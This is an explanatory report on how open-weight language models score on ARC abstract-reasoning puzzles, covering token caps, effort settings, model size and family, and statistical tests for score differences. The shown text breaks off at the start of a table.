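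Running out of room can determine most of a model's score. Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) tested two open-weight reasoning models on *Continual-ARC*, a benchmark of learning over a long series of puzzles. They gave the models three demonstration pairs, a test input and one attempt, with a cap of 32,000 tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B reached the cap before answering in more than 90% of replies. GLM-5.3 Flash reached it in 25% of replies on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 22% on new puzzles the researchers had kept private, and almost none of the replies that reached the cap were correct. On puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI-2, at least half of GLM's replies reached the cap.

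Lenton and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-9B solved 8.5% of the public puzzles, averaged over puzzles. About 13 of its 226 replies were correct. If more than nine in ten replies never reached an answer, at most 22 did, so at least 59% of the answers it gave were correct. Because most replies were unfinished, the 8.5% alone doesn't show that the model can rarely infer a rule. The 59% doesn't measure its real ability either, because the puzzles it finished were probably the easy ones.

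A cap does less harm when comparing one model's scores on two sets of puzzles. GLM's replies reached the cap about equally often on the public and private puzzles, so its similar scores, 26.8% and 26.5%, are still reasonable evidence that the sets are about equally hard for it. The cap matters more when comparing GLM with Qwen, since one finished most of its replies and the other almost none.

Nguyen and Trinh measured how accuracy changes with reasoning length. They ran Qwen3.8-27B, a larger open-weight reasoning model, twice on each of the 172 test inputs in the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation set, with a cap of 64,000 tokens. When the model reached the cap, their software ended its reasoning and made it write a grid immediately.

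| Length of reasoning, in tokens | Attempts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 16,000 | 4 | 2 (50%) |
| 16,000 to 24,000 | 14 | 12 (86%) |
| 24,000 to 32,000 | 27 | 21 (78%) |
| 32,000 to 48,000 | 66 | 40 (61%) |
| 48,000 to 56,000 | 41 | 24 (59%) |
| 56,000 to 64,000 | 24 | 10 (42%) |
| Stopped at the cap | 168 | 14 (8%) |

Nearly half of the attempts reached the cap, and forcing an answer rarely helped. The model was right in 62% of the attempts it finished by itself and in 36% of all attempts. As with the skipped puzzles, accuracy depends heavily on whether the cut-off attempts are counted.

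The model might have solved fewer than 62% of the other puzzles if it had been allowed to continue, because accuracy fell as the reasoning got longer, probably because the model reasons longer about harder puzzles. When Nguyen and Trinh raised the cap on one of the two attempts to 88,000 tokens, the number of test inputs solved in at least one attempt rose from 84 to 89, which may be due to chance.

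### How far off a partial score can be

ARC Prize once published scores from an incomplete run and later from a complete one, so both ways of counting can be checked. The models were OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which are closed, but open-weight models have the same problem. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), at high reasoning effort (a setting that controls how much the model reasons before answering), o3 answered only 37 of 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and o4-mini answered 29. Most of the missing answers were cases where the model failed to respond or timed out.

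| Model, at high effort | Accuracy on puzzles answered | Accuracy with missing replies counted as wrong | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82% of 37 | About 30% | 60.8% |
| o4-mini | 89% of 29 | About 26% | 58.7% |

The later scores come from ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*. One way of counting was more than 20 percentage points too high, and the other was more than 20 points too low.

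ARC Prize warned that the answered puzzles were not a random sample. Answers that came back sooner were more often right, and the puzzles with no reply tended to be ones the models also failed at lower effort. ARC Prize therefore kept the high-effort scores off its leaderboard. For o3 at medium effort, where only 7 of the 100 replies were missing, it counted those as wrong and published 53%. Dividing by the 93 replies instead would give 57%, so the way missing replies are counted matters much less when there are few of them.

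ARC Prize also explains in its later post that its testing software waited for each complete reply over a single connection, which often timed out at higher reasoning settings. A connection timeout can therefore limit a model's output even when the evaluator has set no cap.

### Sharing out a fixed budget

The ARC Prize competition limits total computing time to twelve hours on four graphics processors. Nguyen and Trinh estimated that Qwen3.8-27B can write about 490 tokens per second on this hardware, or 21 million tokens in twelve hours. One run covers about 340 test inputs, which leaves about 62,000 tokens for each. Two attempts at 64,000 tokens each would need about twice that if both used their full allowance.

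Under a time limit, a higher token cap means that fewer puzzles get an answer. With two attempts capped at 64,000 tokens, the model scored 26.8% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It scored 18.9% with a cap of 88,000 because many test inputs received no answer before time ran out. ARC Prize measured 42.4% for the same model without a time limit.

Nguyen and Trinh eventually reached 44.0% within the twelve hours. They started a first attempt of up to 56,000 tokens on every test input before starting any second attempts, which they capped at 32,000. They also fine-tuned the model on its own correct reasoning and had it write a program to check its answer, so the gain can't be credited to the schedule alone. They attribute most of it to how they ran the model and little to the fine-tuning.

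### Replies that stop too early

A model can also end its reply long before any length cap. Nguyen and Trinh found that Qwen3.8-27B sometimes wrote its end-of-turn token, the marker that closes a chat message, in the middle of its reasoning, typically while listing the rows of a grid. The software stops generating at that token, so the software returned an empty answer.

They studied the fault on ten puzzles that ARC Prize's evaluation had recorded as solved by the model, so that a failure would point to their setup. At low reasoning effort, 11 of 26 requests ended early, including every attempt on two of the puzzles. At the steps where the model stopped, the stop token had a probability of between 5% and 62%. A model with a 5% chance of stopping at each of ten points in its reasoning has about a 40% chance of stopping at one of them.

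The repair split each attempt into two requests. The first lowered the score of the end-of-turn token so far that the model could practically never choose it, and let the model reason until it wrote the marker that closes its reasoning. In the second, the model wrote its answer, and the software allowed only text in grid format. All 26 requests then produced a valid grid, up from 15, and accuracy on the ten puzzles rose from 36.7% to 66.7%.

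The fault persisted when they changed several parts of the software and tried two other versions of the model. All of these used reduced-precision weights, so they could not rule out reduced precision as a cause, though they saw no evidence for it.

The model solved 8 of 13 test inputs instead of 5, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. It may also overstate the effect on a full test, because the puzzles were chosen from those the model could already solve, and a repair can recover little on puzzles the model would fail anyway. Counting only the replies that reached the cap would have missed the problem, because the affected replies were short, so an evaluator also has to count empty replies.

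## How do scores differ between model sizes and model families, and why?

Within a model family (the models one developer releases under one name), larger models usually solve more ARC puzzles than smaller ones. Size predicts scores much less well across families and generations. On one set of new puzzles, a 2026 model from Alibaba with 27 billion parameters scored six times as high as the company's 2025 model with 32 billion. Models that differ in size nearly always differ in other ways too, such as their training data and how long they reason before answering, so it is hard to tell how much of a difference in scores comes from size.

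### Early models

Bober-Irizar and Banerjee tested four sizes of LLaMA, which Meta released in 2023, on ARC-AGI-1's 400 training puzzles and 400 harder evaluation puzzles. The table shows how many puzzles each model solved, and how many of the 800 it answered with a grid of the right size.

| Model | Training, first attempt | Training, three attempts | Evaluation, first attempt | Evaluation, three attempts | Right grid size, of 800 |
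|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 7 | 13 | 0 | 1 | 201 |
| LLaMA-13B | 7 | 15 | 1 | 3 | 334 |
| LLaMA-33B | 11 | 24 | 3 | 9 | 429 |
| LLaMA-65B | 18 | 37 | 5 | 13 | 408 |

The largest model has almost ten times as many parameters as the smallest and solved 18 of the 400 training puzzles on the first attempt, while the smallest solved 7. These counts are small, but no column of solved-puzzle counts decreases as the models grow. The larger models also tended to solve the same puzzles as the smaller ones, plus some others.

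Larger models got the grid's size right more often up to 33 billion parameters, but the 65-billion model did no better, so its extra successes came from filling in grids correctly. In one puzzle that only the 65-billion model solved, the 33-billion model left out a row and got one yellow cell wrong, while the two smallest models barely produced a coherent grid.

LLaMA allows a fairly clean comparison of model sizes because Meta trained all four in a similar way, though it trained the two larger models on about 1.4 trillion tokens and the two smaller ones on about 1 trillion.

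Models of the same size can also score differently. LLaMA-7B and OpenAI's older GPT-3 Curie both have about 6.7 billion parameters. LLaMA-7B solved 7 training puzzles on the first attempt and wrote 201 grids of the right size, while Curie solved 1 and wrote 85 grids of the right size.

*Abstract Visual Reasoning Enabled by Language* (Camposampiero, Houmard and colleagues, 2023) found a smoother trend across five sizes of the open-weight family BLOOM, from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Accuracy on the training puzzles rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so each doubling in size added about the same number of solved puzzles.

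Their models had more help than LLaMA did. A program found the objects in each grid and described their shapes, positions and colours in words. The language model then described the missing output, and the program turned this description back into a grid. Each model also had ten guesses per puzzle and needed only one to be correct, so a model that was usually wrong could still solve many puzzles. The trend is therefore better evidence that size helps than of how often a model of a given size can solve a puzzle.

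In a 2025 comparison, Wu and colleagues gave 100 training puzzles to smaller and larger models from two open-weight families that follow instructions but do not reason at length. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model solved 2 and its larger Mixtral 8x7B solved 3. Meta's Llama-3-8B solved 5 and Llama-3-70B solved 9. The larger model did better in both families, although Llama-3-8B beat Mixtral 8x7B. The differences are only a few puzzles, so some could be due to chance.

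The same researchers then wrote 600 simpler puzzles, each using a single operation, which show where the extra size helped.

| Operation | Mistral 7B | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change an object's colour | 15% | 57% | 39% | 92% |
| Fill an enclosed region | 9% | 50% | 63% | 64% |
| Move an object | 2% | 2% | 1% | 8% |
| Copy an object to a new place | 2% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
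| Mirror the grid | 1% | 5% | 2% | 7% |

The larger models were much better at changing colours and, in Mistral's case, at filling regions. They were hardly better at moving or copying objects. Many full ARC puzzles combine operations, and Llama-3-70B would still fail most of the time on a puzzle that needs both a colour change and a move. This may be why an almost ninefold increase in size raised Llama-3's score on full puzzles by only four points.

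### ConceptARC-100

Reasoning models now score far higher than this. The 1,600 puzzles that Mondorf and colleagues generated to study models' internal activations also serve as a test called ConceptARC-100. It has 100 puzzles for each of the 16 concepts in the older ConceptARC, such as "Above and Below", "Count" and "Copy".

The researchers built each puzzle from a layout, a selector that picks out certain objects, and an action that changes them. One layout, for example, is a hollow yellow rectangle with single red cells around it. If the selector picks the objects inside the rectangle and the action turns them green, the result is an "Inside and Outside" puzzle. If the selector instead picks the objects above some reference object, the result is an "Above and Below" puzzle.

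Each puzzle is a program, so it can produce any number of input and output pairs. The researchers made three demonstration pairs and ten test inputs for each puzzle, then checked every puzzle by hand. They corrected the 6.2% in which the rule was inconsistent or the demonstrations were ambiguous. An independent annotator who saw the finished puzzles picked the intended concept 96.75% of the time.

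They tested eight open-weight reasoning models with reasoning turned on, using each developer's recommended sampling settings, and ran each model three times. The scores are the percentage of test inputs for which the model's grid was exactly right. Models solve all ten test inputs of a puzzle much less often. The last two columns show scores for the concepts "Center", where the rule depends mostly on position, and "Order", where the solver often has to compare objects by height, width or number of cells and rearrange them.

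| Model | Developer | All 16 concepts | "Center" | "Order" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Alibaba | 63.5% | 83.3% | 40.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 58.0% | 80.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | 45.4% | 79.9% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Alibaba | 32.9% | 61.7% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI | 28.1% | 60.8% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 10.5% | 24.8% | 1.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Microsoft | 7.1% | 19.2% | 0.2% |
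| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 4.0% | 5.8% | 0.2% |

In all three families tested at two sizes, the larger model scored higher. Tripling Qwen3.5 from 9 billion to 27 billion parameters almost doubled its score, while a sixfold increase in GPT-OSS, from 20 billion to 120 billion, raised its score by about 60%. The relative gain was larger on hard concepts. Qwen3.5-27B scored about a third higher than Qwen3.5-9B on the easier concept "Center" and more than four times as high on the harder "Order".

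The gap between two model families depends on which concepts the test includes and how it weights them, and a different choice might also change some of the rankings. Gemma beat GPT-OSS-120B by 12.6 points overall, but the two were within a point on "Center", on extracting objects and on moving objects to a boundary. Most of Gemma's lead came from a few concepts, including one about the top and bottom of a grid, where it scored 73.6% and GPT-OSS-120B scored 35.6%. Qwen3.5-27B beat Gemma on 12 of the 16 concepts, but Gemma was ahead on the other four, including judging whether things are the same or different.

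### A newer model against a larger one

The four Qwen models in the table form two generations, each with a smaller and a larger model.

| Generation | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (2025) | 8B: 4.0% | 32B: 10.5% |
| Qwen3.5 (2026) | 9B: 32.9% | 27B: 63.5% |

The larger model scored 2.6 times as high as the smaller one in the first generation and 1.9 times as high in the second. Between generations, the score rose about eightfold for the smaller models and sixfold for the larger ones. A year of development therefore raised scores considerably more than having three or four times as many parameters did. The newer 9B model beat the older 32B model on all 16 concepts.

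The test doesn't show which changes between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 raised the scores. Besides parameter count, two models with different names may differ in training data, release date, training for reasoning, reasoning effort, tokeniser, context window, and the share of parameters active on each token, among other things.

Training data could matter a great deal. *ARC Prize 2025* argues that the performance of current reasoning models is tied to how well their training covers the knowledge a task needs. A model trained on many grids, or on similar puzzles, may recognise a type of rule that another model has to work out. ConceptARC-100 offers an extreme example. Mondorf and colleagues trained a network called VARC from scratch on the demonstration pairs of the test's own 1,600 puzzles, which the language models saw only in the prompt. VARC has about 18 million parameters and scored 17.6%, well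 ahead of Qwen3-32B, which has almost 1,800 times as many. Because VARC trained on the test puzzles, its score is weak evidence of general ability, but it does show that the right training can outweigh a very large difference in size.

Scores depend on release date because developers change their data and methods over time, often without changing the model's size or publishing what they did. In ARC Prize's results table, DeepSeek's V4 Flash scored 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026. V4.1 Flash scored 72.9% in September, and an updated version of it scored 78.1% in October. All three have "Flash" in their names, so the result of comparing DeepSeek with another family would depend on the month.

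Reasoning training probably explains much of the difference in scores between the 2023 and 2026 models. It can't by itself explain why Qwen3-32B did so badly, since that model was also trained to reason and ran with reasoning turned on. Alibaba may have trained its newer models to reason for longer, or on more varied problems.

The tokeniser and the context window probably matter less than they did in 2023. Developers usually keep one tokeniser for a whole generation of models, so it can't explain a gap between two sizes within that generation, though it may affect comparisons between families. Even the longest public evaluation puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 takes fewer than 10,000 tokens, while recent models can handle hundreds of thousands. An evaluator's limit on answer length is now more likely to affect the score than the context window is.

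### Total and active parameters

Many recent open-weight models are mixtures of experts. An ordinary, or dense, model uses all its parameters to process every token. In a mixture of experts, each layer contains many blocks called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The model's memory needs depend on its total number of parameters, but the computation it does for each token depends only on how many are active.

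A model's total and active parameter counts can be very different. According to Nguyen and Trinh, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is a mixture-of-experts model with 512 experts per layer and 125 billion parameters, of which 6 billion are active on any token. Qwen3.8-27B is dense, so it uses all 27 billion of its parameters on every token. Flash-Next therefore has more than four times as many total parameters as Qwen3.8-27B but less than a quarter as many active ones. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models are also mixtures of experts, so comparing GPT-OSS-120B with the dense Qwen3.5-27B by the numbers in their names is misleading.

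Nguyen and Trinh ran both Qwen3.8 models within the competition's twelve-hour limit. Flash-Next scored 56.7% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and Qwen3.8-27B scored 44.0%. This could mean that total parameters matter more than active ones, but the runs also differed in other ways. Flash-Next had a tool for checking programs, and the researchers had removed some of its experts to save memory.

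The public leaderboard has a cleaner comparison within one family. Thinking Machines, an American company, released Inkling in July 2026 and Inkling Small two weeks later. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026). Inkling Small has 276 billion, 12 billion of them active, according to Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026). The table below covers open-weight models that ARC Prize lists for July and August 2026. The size of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), and a dash means that no size is given.

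| Model | Date in ARC Prize's table | Total parameters | Active parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 15 July 2026 | 975 billion | 41 billion | 79.5% | 36.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | — | 94.5% | 60.4% |
| Inkling Small | 30 July 2026 | 276 billion | 12 billion | 84.0% | 40.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14 August 2026 | 27 billion | 27 billion | 87.5% | 42.4% |
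| GLM-5.3-Flash | 26 August 2026 | — | — | 91.0% | 65.8% |

Inkling Small did slightly better than Inkling on both editions with less than a third of the parameters, whether total or active. The gap on ARC-AGI-2 is only about four puzzles out of 120, so it is safer to call the two models equal than to call the smaller one better. Qwen3.8-27B scored higher than both, though Inkling has 36 times as many parameters.

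Higher ARC-AGI-2 scores have appeared since, including one from DeepSeek's October version of V4.1 Flash. In November 2026, ARC Prize added Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 81.7% and Inkling 2 Mini at 49.3%. Its table doesn't show which models are open-weight, but DeepSeek and Thinking Machines have both published the weights of earlier models. Inkling 2 Small scored about twice as high as Inkling Small did in July, so a new generation again made far more difference than the size gap between models in the first generation.

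### Reasoning effort

The scores in the last table are the best that ARC Prize measured for each model. Changing a model's reasoning effort can move the score more than switching to a different model.

ARC Prize's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives results at three settings. Nguyen and Trinh report ARC Prize's figures for Qwen3.8-27B at its lowest and highest settings, and Lenton and colleagues report leaderboard scores for three settings of GPT-6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model. All scores below are on semi-private puzzles.

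| Model | Puzzles | Low | Medium | High | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 65.7% | — | 86.7% | 94.5% |
| Kimi K3 | ARC-AGI-2 | 12.4% | — | 55.0% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | ARC-AGI-2 | 22.8% | — | — | 42.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | ARC-AGI-1 | 37.7% | 61.0% | 70.3% | — |

On ARC-AGI-2, K3 scored 48 points higher at its highest setting than at low effort, while the best and worst models in the previous table are only 29 points apart. Just over 5 of those 48 points came from the step between high effort and the highest setting. Luna also gained more from low to medium than from medium to high. ARC Prize says the lines connecting each model's scores at different settings on its leaderboard typically flatten as reasoning time increases.

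A higher effort setting helps more on harder puzzles. Going from low effort to the highest setting multiplied K3's score by about 1.4 on ARC-AGI-1 and by almost five on the harder ARC-AGI-2, probably because testing more candidate rules matters more when a puzzle combines several steps. However, K3 failed several public evaluation puzzles at the highest setting that it had solved at high effort.

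The ranking of two models can change with the reasoning effort setting. At low effort, Qwen3.8-27B solved nearly twice as many ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as K3, which has about a hundred times as many parameters. At their highest settings, K3 was 18 points ahead. Each developer defines "low" for itself, and it may mean a few hundred tokens of reasoning for one model and many thousands for another, so comparing models at settings with the same name isn't fair. Mondorf and colleagues ran the GPT-OSS models at high effort and turned reasoning on for the others, but this doesn't guarantee that the models reasoned for similar lengths.

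Models can also be compared by cost. At its highest setting, K3 cost $1.59 per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, while Qwen3.8-27B cost $0.45. K3 solved about 1.4 times as many puzzles at 3.5 times the price. Someone with a fixed budget might prefer the smaller model, or might run K3 at high effort, where it still solved 55.0%. Prices vary by provider and change often, so they are a rough substitute for counting tokens or computation.

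### When general ability and ARC scores disagree

ARC sometimes ranks models very differently from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from several benchmarks. This suggests that ARC scores don't simply follow how good a model is overall.

Lenton and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with GPT-6 Luna. GLM scored 42 on the index and Luna scored 33 at high effort. GLM's widest lead was on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, where it scored 33% and Luna 5%. But on 50 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with three demonstration pairs and one attempt, GLM solved 26.8% and Luna 62.5%.

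The difference in settings makes it doubtful that Luna is much better at finding rules and GLM is better at other things. GLM ran at medium effort and Luna at high, and a quarter of GLM's replies reached the cap of 32,000 tokens, almost none of them correct. Even if all of those replies had been correct, GLM would have solved about 52%, less than the 55.0% Luna solved at medium effort, so the cap alone can't explain the gap. At low effort, however, Luna solved only 25.8%, about the same as GLM at medium.

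GLM-5.3-Flash outscored Luna in ARC Prize's own tests, the reverse of Lenton and colleagues' result. On the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, GLM scored 91.0% at its best setting and Luna scored 70.3% at high effort. The two tests use different puzzles and rules, and ARC Prize allows two attempts. But Luna's score differs by only about 8 points between the tests, while GLM's differs by 64. If the puzzles or the extra attempt explained the reversal, Luna's score should have changed by a similar amount. Most of the reversal therefore probably comes from GLM's lower effort and shorter cap. This isn't certain, because Luna may also have settings above high, and the index may have tested GLM at a different effort.

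The two models also scored about the same in another part of the study, which gave them more help by letting them run code, request up to eight demonstrations and retry after a wrong answer. In the second half of a long run, when each model had already seen every puzzle, GLM solved 93% of new test inputs and Luna between 93% and 95%.

A second disagreement between the index and ARC involves size. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, noted that this score equalled that of GPT-5.6 Luna and was one point below that of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion parameters. ARC Prize's results for the same three models are:

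| Model | Parameters | Intelligence Index | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 52 | 87.5% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Not published | 52 | 90.7% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | 1.7 trillion | 53 | 90.5% | 61.3% |

The three models score almost equally on the index and close together on ARC-AGI-1, but the small Qwen model is 17 to 19 points behind on ARC-AGI-2. One possible explanation is that larger models can keep track of more steps and conditions, which ARC-AGI-2 requires more often. Another is that the other two developers trained their models more on puzzles of this kind. Qwen3.8-27B is also unusual in using a less compute-intensive form of attention in 48 of its 64 layers, which could affect how well it compares distant cells. Results from only three models aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

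### What it would take to isolate size

To measure the effect of size alone, a developer would have to train several models that differ only in their number of parameters, using the same training text, tokeniser and architecture. Either all the models would have to be dense or all would need the same proportion of active parameters. Training every size on the same amount of text may undertrain the largest models, but training larger models on more text changes size and data together, as happened in LLaMA. A careful study would therefore train each size on at least two amounts of text.

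Next, the researchers would test the models before any training to follow instructions or reason, then give every model the same reasoning training and test it again. Suppose the large model goes from solving 5% of the puzzles to 60%, and the small one from 2% to 30%. The ratio between them would stay about the same, but the gap would grow from 3 points to 30, which would suggest that the reasoning training benefits the larger model more in absolute terms. Researchers can't learn this by comparing only finished models, because developers may give their larger models more reasoning training or better data.

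The test would also need to give every model the same prompt and run it at the same numerical precision. The evaluator would measure how many tokens each model writes, instead of using effort settings, and compare accuracy at several equal token limits, raising them until scores stop changing. New puzzles from a generator like that of Mondorf and colleagues would keep the test out of the training data and provide enough test inputs to measure small differences. Repeated runs would show how much each score varies by chance.

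No published comparison in this section meets all these conditions. The LLaMA and BLOOM experiments come closest to meeting the conditions on training, but they are from 2023, and the models solved so few puzzles without help that differences between them are hard to measure. The ConceptARC-100 comparison meets the conditions on testing much better, but its models had all finished their developers' training, and the developers publish little about that training.

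Few recent studies test base models on ARC, since most evaluators now test reasoning models. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2026) found in *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* that Meta's Llama 3.2-1B, which has 1 billion parameters, solved none of the 400 evaluation puzzles without further training. They had to fine-tune it on the training puzzles before using it to compare their methods.

This is little evidence about size, because LLaMA-7B also solved none of those puzzles on its first attempt, despite being several times larger. A score of zero is also a weak measurement, since a model that solves one puzzle in 200 on average would still score zero out of 400 about one time in seven. To compare small base models, researchers would need easier puzzles, such as Wu and colleagues' single operations, or a more lenient measure. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee suggested counting how often a model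 gets the grid's size right. On that measure, LLaMA-13B clearly beat LLaMA-7B, 334 to 201, even though each solved 7 training puzzles.

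## When is a difference between two scores large enough to count?

On the 400 public training puzzles, LLaMA-33B solved 11 at the first attempt and LLaMA-7B solved 7. The larger model may really be better, or the set may happen to contain a few puzzles that suit it. Scores also change when a model runs the same test twice, and when evaluators score the same answers by different rules.

### The margin on one score

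A score on 120 puzzles is an estimate of how often the model would solve puzzles of that kind. If it solves a proportion *p* of *n* puzzles, the usual 95% confidence interval is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A score's standard error measures how much the score would typically vary between equally large sets of similar puzzles. It is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the score as a proportion and n is the number of puzzles. Intervals that extend about two standard errors either side of the score contain the model's true rate about 95% of the time. For a score of 40% on 120 puzzles, the standard error is 4.5 points, so the interval runs from about 31% to 49%.

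| Puzzles | Margin on a score of 40% | Gap needed between two such scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 points | 19 points |
| 120 | 8.8 points | 12 points |
| 400 | 4.8 points | 7 points |
| 1,600 | 2.4 points | 3.4 points |

The last column treats the two scores as independent, so the margin on their difference is about 1.4 times the margin on one score. Two models can therefore differ reliably even if their intervals overlap a little, since the intervals overlap until the scores differ by twice the margin.

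By this standard, several gaps in the previous section are too small to count. On the 120 semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.4% and Inkling scored 36.5%, a gap of 5.9 points, which is well within 12. Kimi K3 scored 60.4%, 18 points above Qwen, so that gap is probably real. The formula is only approximate here, because ARC-AGI-2 gives partial credit on puzzles with several test inputs.

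The simple formula fails for very low scores. A model that solves nothing gets a margin of zero, as if it could never solve any puzzle. The Wilson interval avoids this:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

The 95% Wilson interval for a score of 0 out of 400 puzzles runs from 0% to 1.0%. For LLaMA-7B, which solved 7 of 400, it runs from 0.9% to 3.6%, and for LLaMA-33B, which solved 11, from 1.5% to 4.9%. The two LLaMA intervals overlap too much to show which model is better.

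All these formulas treat each result as independent, which is wrong when results are related. ConceptARC-100 has 16,000 test inputs, but each rule covers ten of them, and a model that misses the rule will probably fail most of the ten. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of language model tests, recommends clustered standard errors in such cases. They widen the margin according to how closely results within a group agree.

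At a score of 58%, 16,000 independent results would give a margin of error of 0.8 points. If a model always got all ten inputs for a rule right or all ten wrong, there would be only 1,600 independent results, and the margin would be 2.4 points. Qwen3.5-27B's 5.5-point lead over Gemma 4 31B is large enough to count even then.

### Two models on the same puzzles

In most comparisons, both models attempt the same puzzles. Puzzles that both solve or neither solves do not help show which model is better, so McNemar's test uses only those that exactly one model solved.

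Suppose model A solves 48 of 120 puzzles and model B solves 58. The rows show two ways this could happen.

| | Both solved | Only A solved | Only B solved | Neither solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the same puzzles | 46 | 2 | 12 | 60 |
| Often different puzzles | 28 | 20 | 30 | 42 |

If the models were equally good, each puzzle that only one of them solved would be equally likely to have been solved by A or B. In the top row, B solved 12 of the 14 such puzzles. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance about 1.3% of the time. In the bottom row, B solved 30 of 50, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 20% of the time. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if this probability is below 5%, so B's lead is significant only in the top row. An unpaired comparison would not find B's lead significant in either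 row, since the gap is only 8 points.

*MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of a Yiddish language model, uses this coin-flip calculation and explains that pairing makes the test more powerful because it controls for the difficulty of each item. With many flips, there is a quicker approximation, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives as:

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

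Here *b* is the number of puzzles that only the first model solved, and *c* is the number that only the second solved. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The bottom row gives 81/50, or 1.62, which is not significant. The library *evalci* (2026) uses the exact calculation when *b* + *c* is below 25 and the approximation otherwise.

Comparing the models puzzle by puzzle does not make the difference between 7 and 11 solved puzzles significant at the 5% level. In the most favourable case for LLaMA-33B, it solved every puzzle LLaMA-7B solved and four more. If each model were equally likely to be the one that solved each of those four, the same model would solve all four 12.5% of the time. That probability falls below 5% only with six or more such puzzles.

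The difference between LLaMA-65B's 18 solved puzzles and LLaMA-7B's 7 is large enough to count. Their Wilson intervals overlap slightly, but the paired test gives a p-value below 5% regardless of how many puzzles both models solved. The test is most sensitive when the larger model solves every puzzle the smaller one does, and the larger models tended to do this. If LLaMA-65B solved all 7 of LLaMA-7B's puzzles, the p-value is about 0.1%.

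Very different solvers don't follow this pattern. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee also tested DreamCoder, a system that searches for short programs with the help of a neural network. DreamCoder solved 70 training puzzles and GPT-4 solved 85 with three guesses, but only about 26 puzzles were solved by both. That leaves about 59 that only GPT-4 solved and 44 that only DreamCoder solved. The approximation gives 1.9, so GPT-4's lead of 15 puzzles isn't significant. If GPT-4 had solved every puzzle DreamCoder did plus 15 more, the same lead would be highly significant.

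Nguyen and Trinh used a paired test to check whether fine-tuning had improved Qwen3.8-27B. With one attempt and a cap of 64,000 tokens, the fine-tuned model solved 63 of the 172 public ARC-AGI-2 test inputs and the original solved 57. The fine-tuned model solved 29 inputs that the original missed, but missed 23 that the original solved. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time.

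### The same model, run twice

Most reasoning models choose their tokens partly at random, so a second run can reason differently and reach a different answer. Nguyen and Trinh measured the effect with a grid model of 4 billion parameters, which writes the answer grid directly after brief retraining on each puzzle. They ran each of nine configurations two to five times without changing anything, for a total of 27 runs. On the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the standard deviation between runs of the same configuration was 1.94 points, roughly the typical distance of one run from its configuration's average. One configuration scored 33.47, 34.44, 27.78, 32.36 and 32.22.

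A single run's score has a standard deviation of 1.94 points, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.94 × √2, or 2.7 points. Two configurations that have each run once must therefore differ by about 5.4 points, or two standard deviations, before run-to-run variation alone becomes an unlikely explanation. Averaging makes smaller differences detectable, because the average of four runs varies half as much as a single run.

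This noise is smaller than the uncertainty from the choice of puzzles. If a model had a 32% chance of solving each puzzle, its score on 120 puzzles would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. The observed standard deviation of 1.94 points suggests that, for most puzzles, the grid model either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. Researchers need to allow only for run-to-run noise when judging whether a change helped on these puzzles, but they also need to allow for the choice of puzzles before claiming that it helps on ARC-style puzzles in general.

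The 1.94 figure may not hold for other models. Nguyen and Trinh assumed it for their two larger reasoning models because they had too few repeated runs to measure it. Two identical runs of Qwen3.8-27B both scored 26.81%, but two runs can easily agree by luck. On the public puzzles, two sets of single attempts by the same model solved 59 and 64 inputs.

A model can also get similar totals in two runs even when the puzzles it solves change a lot. *PotARCin* uses a stricter test than usual, requiring a model to apply each puzzle's rule in five different ways. On this test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 185 of 400 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both.

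| Model | Passed in run 1 | Passed in run 2 | Passed in both |
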